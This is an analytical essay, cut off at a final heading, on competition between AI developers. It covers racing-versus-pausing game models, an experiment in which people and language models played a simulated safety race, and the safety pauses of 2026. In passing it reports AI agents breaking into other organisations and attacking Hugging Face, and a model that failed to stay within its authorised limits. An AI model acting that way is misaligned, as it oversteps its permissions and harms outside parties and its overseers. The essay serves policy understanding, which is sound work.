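At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). To show when two such leaders would slow down, a model must let each respond to the other.

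### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, imagine two companies that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. The frontier is the capability level of the more advanced company. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, there is some chance each year of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever company caused it. This chance may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold reaches the frontier.

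A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, each company's profit grows at α − β a year if both go at full speed.

The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on the companies' positions. If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then move with it at speed g. If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. If one company is ahead, the follower goes at full speed while the leader chooses when, if ever, to slow down and let the follower draw level.

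Suppose the hazard is a constant λ a year anywhere above the threshold, and two level companies are exactly on it. Both discount future profits at a rate r. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a rate a is worth 1/(r − a) today. If both companies pace, there is no hazard and profits grow at g(α − β), so each company's future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, because a company earns each year's profit only if no disaster has happened yet. Racing is therefore worth

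1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by moving at speed g instead of 1. If safety advances half as fast as capability could (g = 0.5) and a joint race would raise profits by about 10% a year (α − β = 0.1), the limit is 5% a year. Below that limit the companies can't keep pacing together. Either could race alone and do at least as well as in a joint race, since its rival could never get ahead of it.

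Above 5%, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race. The table shows the possible equilibria if α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

The upper limit is (1 − g)α. It is higher than the lower one because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both companies slow down, each loses some growth from its own capability but regains part of it because its rival is weaker. A company whose rival never slows down regains nothing, and its restraint makes the world safer only until the rival catches up and sets the frontier. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a company with a small lead keeps to the threshold until such a rival catches up, and then has to race. It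 earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Above the upper limit, the hazard is bad enough that a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

Between the limits, the companies can both keep to the threshold if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from it.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the two limits to 2% and 6%, because companies that kept to the threshold would give up less growth. This result is more hopeful than that of the static model, in which developers respond to a safer technology by taking fewer precautions. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability could.

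Higher expected profits have the opposite effect. If a joint race would raise profits by 50% a year, pacing would be worthwhile only at a hazard of 25% or more, so developers will tolerate more danger as AI becomes more lucrative. In this model, they count only their own lost profits. They would slow down sooner if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

Whether companies would pause also depends on how far above the threshold they already are. With a hazard of 10%, a discount rate of 15% and the other values as before, two evenly matched companies would pause if safety needed up to about 3.2 years to catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer. Leaders who wait to pause until the danger is obvious may therefore find that pausing is no longer in their interest.

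### Hidden capabilities

A threat to resume racing works only if each company can tell what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep a new model secret for a fixed period before deploying it. During that period, a company can race without its rival knowing. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't close the gap, because both companies are then moving at full speed. Longer secrecy allows a bigger lead, which makes secret racing more tempting.

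Secrecy affects whether pacing can last only when the hazard is between the lower and upper limits, where pacing survives if the delay is short enough. Below the lower limit, pacing fails regardless of the delay, and above the upper limit it survives any delay. The table shows the longest delay at which pacing can last, using their formula with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%. In the second row, profits depend much more on being ahead of the rival.

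| Effects of capability on profit | Hazard of 6% a year | Hazard of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3, β = 0.2 | 1 year | 5.8 years |
| α = 1.1, β = 1.0 | 10 weeks | 10 months |

Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing and customers switch readily to the best model. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months in 2026. If rivals had known nothing about it, that delay would have been too long in only one of the four cases, but that case may describe the AI market best.

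Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded assessors such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress. OpenAI's present terms don't go that far, since Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably exaggerates the temptation to cheat in one respect, because it assumes that a hidden system is harmless until deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm before they were deployed. A company that took this danger seriously would see that racing in secret brings the hazard sooner without making profits arrive any earlier.

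The static model's case for secrecy applies only to developers that are already racing. A developer that wants a pacing agreement should favour openness about internal models.

But a small increase in transparency can make things worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When news of a stop travels slowly, two companies may do best to stop at the same agreed moment. When news travels faster, each is tempted to carry on past that moment and stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. When news travels faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival will notice and follow almost at once. In one example with very little trust, the joint stop fails once the average delay falls below 2.3 periods, and stopping first becomes worthwhile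 only below about 0.6. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that monitoring should be quick if it is to replace trust.

### Three reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of three companies to study why AI companies race as fast as they do. The model runs from the point at which AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the dangerous AI systems that already exist. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

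Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a company to accept the delay.

Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because a month's delay reduces the value of future profits by that much. If one rule bound all three companies, they would lose nothing else by waiting, so they would accept any delay that reduced the hazard by more than that.

A company acting alone considers how much its caution protects itself but ignores the equal benefit to its two rivals. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large, which adds 0.50%.

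The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5%. In Gan's calibration, the prize for winning is half of everything the companies have at stake, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that waits while its rivals proceed is therefore less likely to win that prize.

With N companies, a discount rate of r a month, a prize that makes up a share π of the total stakes, and a number κ for how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, the required reduction is

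Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. That is 33 times what the companies would require under a common rule.

| | Computing power for capability research | Time to reach the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
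| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research would continue even at a share of 0.06%, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months each company would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original stock.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. The 7.5% is therefore what the model needs, beyond discounting and the shared hazard, to explain such a fast race. It isn't evidence that real companies feel a pull of that size.

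The share of the added risk due to the contest also depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the full-speed race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race because a head start would be worth as much as before. Even if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. The same safety share with a common rule on speed would cut the risk to about 4%. One company slowing alone to the pace set by that rule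 would also achieve little. Its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%.

Gan's further conclusion, that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, is too strong because companies in the model choose one research share and can't punish a rival that breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of renewed racing can sustain a pledge without a regulator, as long as the hazard is high enough and secrets don't last too long. But the Accord does little to reduce secrecy, because it doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Gan's model also leaves out the most direct way an audit could reduce speed, which is by finding something alarming enough to stop a training run.

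In the same model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them towards the danger together. Both the contest and the shared-hazard problem would disappear, and the companies would slow to the common-rule pace. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and criminals, who would read the findings too, so the result is more useful for explaining why companies hurry than as a policy.

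### When a moratorium suits both states

States have stronger reasons than companies to fear defeat, but they also have more to lose from a catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would pause the development of superintelligence purely out of self-interest. One state may be ahead of the other, and each either races or pauses. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for a loss of control. W, the winner's advantage, works much like enmity. The important change from the static model is C, which allows a disaster to be worse than defeat.

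A state that races while the other pauses improves its chance of winning, though luck also affects the outcome. The table gives the values of C above which each state would pause, when W = 1 and luck has a fairly small effect. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard does | 1.6 | Any value |
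| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Two equal states will race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a problem of trust, because each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would otherwise race. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

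When one project has a clear lead, it becomes willing to pause at a C of only 1.4, even alone, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard becomes less willing and pauses only if C is above 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6 both pause, and they don't need to trust each other, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause regardless. A lead therefore makes a joint moratorium harder to reach but more secure once C is high enough.

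Reducing the stakes of winning helps in both cases. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can pause together once C exceeds 0.8.

The model's assumptions favour a moratorium. In the model, a pause removes all the danger and one of the states still gets superintelligence in the end, so pausing means waiting until the technology is safe rather than giving it up. The states also choose only once, whereas a real moratorium would have to survive years in which either side could change its mind.

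Roussel and colleagues argue that such a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly recognise the danger. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They describe a trend in public concern, which doesn't show what value a head of government would give C. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

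### Large leads, close races and laggards

In the static model, a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution. Once companies can respond to each other, a large lead can make the leader less cautious, because slowing down gives up the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hazard of 10%, a discount rate of 15%, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, a leader on the threshold would slow down and let its rival draw level if its lead was worth less than about 2.7 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, it would race forever. It would slow down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard was above the upper limit of 15%.

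A leader may lose its advantage more slowly than it expects, though. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading state that pauses while another, six months behind, carries on. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario, then calculated that copying must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress for catching up to take that long. If China's developers depend less than that on American research, they would catch up with the United States sooner.

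Close races are harder to judge because rivals have more reason to agree to a pause but less time to react to cheating. Two level companies have no lead to give up, and two equal states will accept a joint pause at a lower C than unequal ones. But Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between close rivals would therefore be hard to sustain unless they could detect a breach within weeks.

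The models disagree most about laggards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races but does no harm, because only the frontier creates any hazard. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is the main obstacle to a moratorium, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that laggards add to the danger. The more pessimistic view is probably closer to the truth, since a system slightly behind the best one could still cause a disaster, particularly if its developer was careless.

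### What leaders can't measure

These papers use illustrative values in their models, though some could be estimated. Outsiders can estimate a developer's lead by testing released AI models, and can later find out how long the developer kept a model secret. A developer could roughly estimate α, β and the strength of the contest by studying how its sales change when it or a rival releases something better.

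The numbers that determine the outcome are much harder to get. Nobody has a common unit for measuring progress in safety research and progress in capability, so any value of g is a guess. Only a state's leaders know its true C and W, and they may have reasons to misstate them.

The hazard is the hardest quantity to estimate, because there have been no catastrophes to base an estimate on. In the example, companies should race if the hazard is 4% a year and could pace if it is 6%. Ten years without a catastrophe would happen 66% of the time at 4% and 54% of the time at 6%, so even a decade without one would barely help to tell the two apart.

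Suppose the true hazard is 10% but both leaders believe it is 4%. They will race. At a discount rate of 15%, each company's future will then be worth 6.7 times its current annual profit, whereas pacing would have made it worth 10 times. Each company loses a third of its own value, not counting the harm to the public. If the leaders instead believe the hazard is 10% when it is 4%, and they pace, they give up only about a tenth of the value. If leaders think both mistakes are equally likely, the companies' own interests favour caution.

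One mistaken leader is enough to cause a race. Pacing lasts only if both companies think it is better than racing, so the more optimistic leader decides whether it lasts, as in the unilateralist's curse. A leader who believes the hazard is 4% will start racing even if the other correctly believes it is 10%.

In Gan's model of the three companies, the companies could race even without a prize if they estimated the risk to be low. If a full-speed race carried only a 10% risk of catastrophe, an extra month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.63%. Because of discounting and the shared hazard alone, companies would require a 0.75% reduction to accept that delay, so they would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, although these don't assume a race at full speed.

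A serious accident could correct leaders' estimates of the hazard. Coxon's hope that the attack on Hugging Face would help developers agree fits these models if the attack convinced leaders that the hazard was higher than they had thought. But leaders can also get used to accidents they survive, as NASA's engineers did, and then they will race for longer.

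## Does competition lower safety in practice?

In the race models, people respond to a rival roughly as the payoffs suggest. Elias Fernández Domingos (Vrije Universiteit Brussel) and The Anh Han (Teesside University) tested this assumption with paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (published July 2026).

### An AI race for £2

Each volunteer played a company racing against one other volunteer. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned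 a few points in each round.

| Points per round | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned a player more in every round, but it also raised the risk of a setback at the end that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

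Players in all three groups had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110 points and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of losing them. But the opponent can see the choice and respond. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect 61 points in the 10% group, slightly more than from playing safe, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

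Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn up to £5 more. Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly recorded (pre-registered) two predictions. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice between six gambles, would choose Unsafe more often.

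Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't predict whether they would choose Unsafe. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is only just statistically significant, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allows for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk has no clear effect.

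After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis (p = 0.048). In a nearly identical analysis that left out the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

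A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group that faced no competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit rivals and bystanders too. People may be more careful when others could get hurt, or less careful because they bear only part of the loss.

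### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check. The researchers compared the first five rounds of 60 sequences of play from each model with the first five rounds played by the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
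|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average in this table is close to the human average, but it played differently. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with each side choosing Safe. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to the opponent's last move, GPT-5-nano to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models to the maximum risk.

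The models may not have understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. It also played differently when the researchers swapped the code letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe. A model that avoids anything labelled "unsafe" would look cautious in this game without having weighed the risk, so the low figures for the Claude models are weak evidence of good judgement.

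In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

In a game played for £2, ordinary people copied a rival's corner-cutting, and those who liked gambling did so no more than the others. This suggests that hiring a cautious chief executive may not stop a company from copying its rivals. The game can show that this mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in a company, where leaders have lawyers, staff, regulators and years to think. Leaders also see much less of their rivals than the volunteers did. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable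 standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If leaders imitate what they believe their rivals are doing, a false rumour of corner-cutting could be as harmful as actual corner-cutting.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had felt pressure to complete the tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.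 This is probably true of routine tests, but automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Developers have also published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. Competition is a poor excuse for these delays, because writing a report takes little time compared with training a model. A company that publishes one late has probably given it a low priority. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which should remove any advantage in waiting.

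### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires in a given area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the attack on Hugging Face, so this clause may have changed.

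The conditions make the clause less alarming than an unconditional right to match the least careful competitor. But suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, one developer releases a model at 40, and three others at 80 have this clause. Each of the three could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the first. If they did, the least careful developer would have determined the level of safeguards at all four.

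The reasoning behind the clause works for misuse but not for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to provide the same help protects few people. But a second poorly contained system can escape whether or not the first one does. A sensible clause would let a developer relax its protections against misuse when a rival has made them pointless, but never its protections against losing control of its own system.

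Anthropic made a similar move in two steps. Its first scaling policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 the company rolled back the commitment to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. According to the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

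This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. The change might still have been the right decision. A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and it could lead legislators to think they needn't act. But the old promise had value even if Anthropic might have broken it, because staff and journalists could have held the company to it. Under the new policy, they would have to argue about how large a lead counts as significant.

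### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had delayed a model despite competitive pressure before. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed the model was less capable than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, quotes him as calling the delay "painful".

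The delays of 2026 were much longer.

| Developer and month | What it held back | Known cost | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run until 28 August | "Great cost", plus monitoring | Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and outside cybersecurity tests | Not known | OpenAI paused too |
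| OpenAI, September | 11 days of training and evaluation of its most capable models | "Real competitive cost" | Anthropic kept updating its best models that autumn |
| OpenAI, from late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model until at least January, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff | The same four from Google |

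OpenAI's slowdown began on 7 August, when the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its models over cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later.

On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week training pause and said it had "incurred great cost" in building new safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Smaller training runs and product work continued. The clearest figure is the 20% overhead for monitoring, but OpenAI measures it only against the computing power the monitored models use. If those models used a quarter of the company's computing power, the overhead would be about 5% of the company's total. OpenAI won't pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's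 *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI's research as a whole hardly stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, around the time of the pause. The count doesn't measure the experiments' size, and researchers may have run many small ones because the large ones were on hold. Still, it suggests that OpenAI paused the work it considered most dangerous and kept most of its staff busy.

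In the same week, The Next Web reported Anthropic's view that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. The two are consistent if pausing some training environments didn't delay its main schedule, but in that case the pause was probably a small sacrifice.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI's business more than delaying a training run would have, because a developer can sometimes catch up after a delay but loses customers at once when it withholds a finished model. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, and OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile Freedom Bunker article about Amodei's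 proposals, reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Anthropic's six-week November delay would therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of the lead over China. A week's delay also loses more progress than it used to. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a delay of almost 12 weeks would have without that help.

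The delay doesn't stop all progress, because pretraining is only the first large stage of training and research on methods can continue. How Anthropic used the time is therefore good evidence of whether it really slowed down. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Taking these people off capability work sacrifices progress in a way that changing a date alone would not. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security faults.

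Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse, and delayed full internal use of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei referred to "costly delays" without attributing them to any safety incident.

### Why they cut corners and why they stopped

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. He therefore accepts about a fifth of that delay when his company acts alone, though his view of the danger is the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait and people who lobby for a law often ask for more than they expect to get. But most of the gap is hard to explain without competition,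 and this fits the race models, in which companies accept far more delay under a common rule.

But competition alone can't explain how long developers pause. They were competing at least as hard in late 2026 as in February 2025, yet their pauses grew from days to weeks. The danger also grew over that time, and developers had seen some of it themselves.

Some safety failures come from carelessness and give no developer a lead. Google, Meta and Anthropic all had models that broke into other organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Anthropic blamed faulty configuration. Letting a model onto the internet by mistake doesn't make a test faster. Hurrying may make such mistakes more likely, but a developer with no rivals could make them too. Leaders also have a motive to blame competition, because pressure from rivals sounds like a better excuse than their own failure to check.

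**Publicity.** Amodei's announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and his proposals could help established companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies keep out later competitors. This objection applies more to the laws Amodei wants than to the delay, which by itself gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Publicity is a poor explanation for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company that wanted praise would probably have announced the decision, which instead became public through a Wall Street Journal report.

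Legal exposure helps to explain why OpenAI paused in August and September. Its agents had broken into another company, so OpenAI had good reason to expect investigators and lawsuits, and California did sue in November. By pausing, a company can show a court that it took the problem seriously. Legal exposure explains Anthropic's November delay less well. According to Mowshowitz on thezvi, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with new safety laws, and a company moved mainly by fear of lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that.

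Some evidence suggests that the August pauses reflected sincere concern. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, as saying that month that researchers were worried because the problem had proved older and more widespread than they first thought. But Shipper was an outsider describing other companies' staff. An open letter from AI companies' employees about pacing frontier AI development is firmer evidence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry thought it had led directly to the pauses, according to Fortune (2026). Roon, an anonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

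As that remark suggests, the pauses of August and September all came after developers had found their agents doing something alarming. These incidents explain the timing better than any change in competition, because they frightened staff, attracted lawyers and gave leaders a reason that investors could understand. Competition better explains why the pauses were short and narrow, and why the written promises contain exceptions. Anthropic's November delay is the main exception to this account of the timing, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

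This record cannot show how much competition has reduced safety, because every frontier developer has rivals and there is no developer without them for comparison. Companies also announce their pauses but not the tests they skip, so the public record makes their safety practices look better than they are.

### Whether competition can reward safety

Amodei says that when one developer shows a precaution to be practical, customers, the press and recruits can push its rivals to adopt it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

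Developers have copied each other's precautions several times. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. The promise to admit embedded assessors spread faster. Anthropic made it first, OpenAI matched it within the same month, and the White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry. OpenAI probably would not have acted so quickly without Anthropic's example.

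But developers can copy each other's exceptions as easily as their precautions. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed for weaker safeguards in response to a rival, and OpenAI's framework did the same six months later. Developers can also copy the form of a precaution without its substance. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy Californian law and keeps another "for real". OpenAI also gives its assessors less access than Altman promised.

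Amodei cites as evidence what recruits tell the companies they turned down, but Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a responsible practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effect is usually good. A better test would also include people who rejected Anthropic's offers, and would compare the pay and computing power that each company offered.

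The need to keep customers should lead developers to stop agents from deleting customers' files or leaking their data, but it gives them much less reason to protect everyone else. "Safety is the product", Semafor wrote of OpenAI's slowdown, and the argument is that a company whose agents misbehave won't last because nobody will keep buying unreliable AI. But suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would fall on its customers. The customers would pay at most $4 million for it, so a developer that cared only about sales would leave it out, even though the public would be far better off with it.

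Customers and recruits can also reward only the precautions they can see. They can tell whether a company admits outside assessors or publishes a safety framework, but it is harder to tell how thoroughly it tested a model or whether it ignored an alarm. They notice at once when its best model is three months behind. The race to the top should therefore work best for easy, visible precautions and worst for slowing down, the precaution Amodei now thinks is most urgent. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model on safety grounds, and Google then released four models.

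## One project or many

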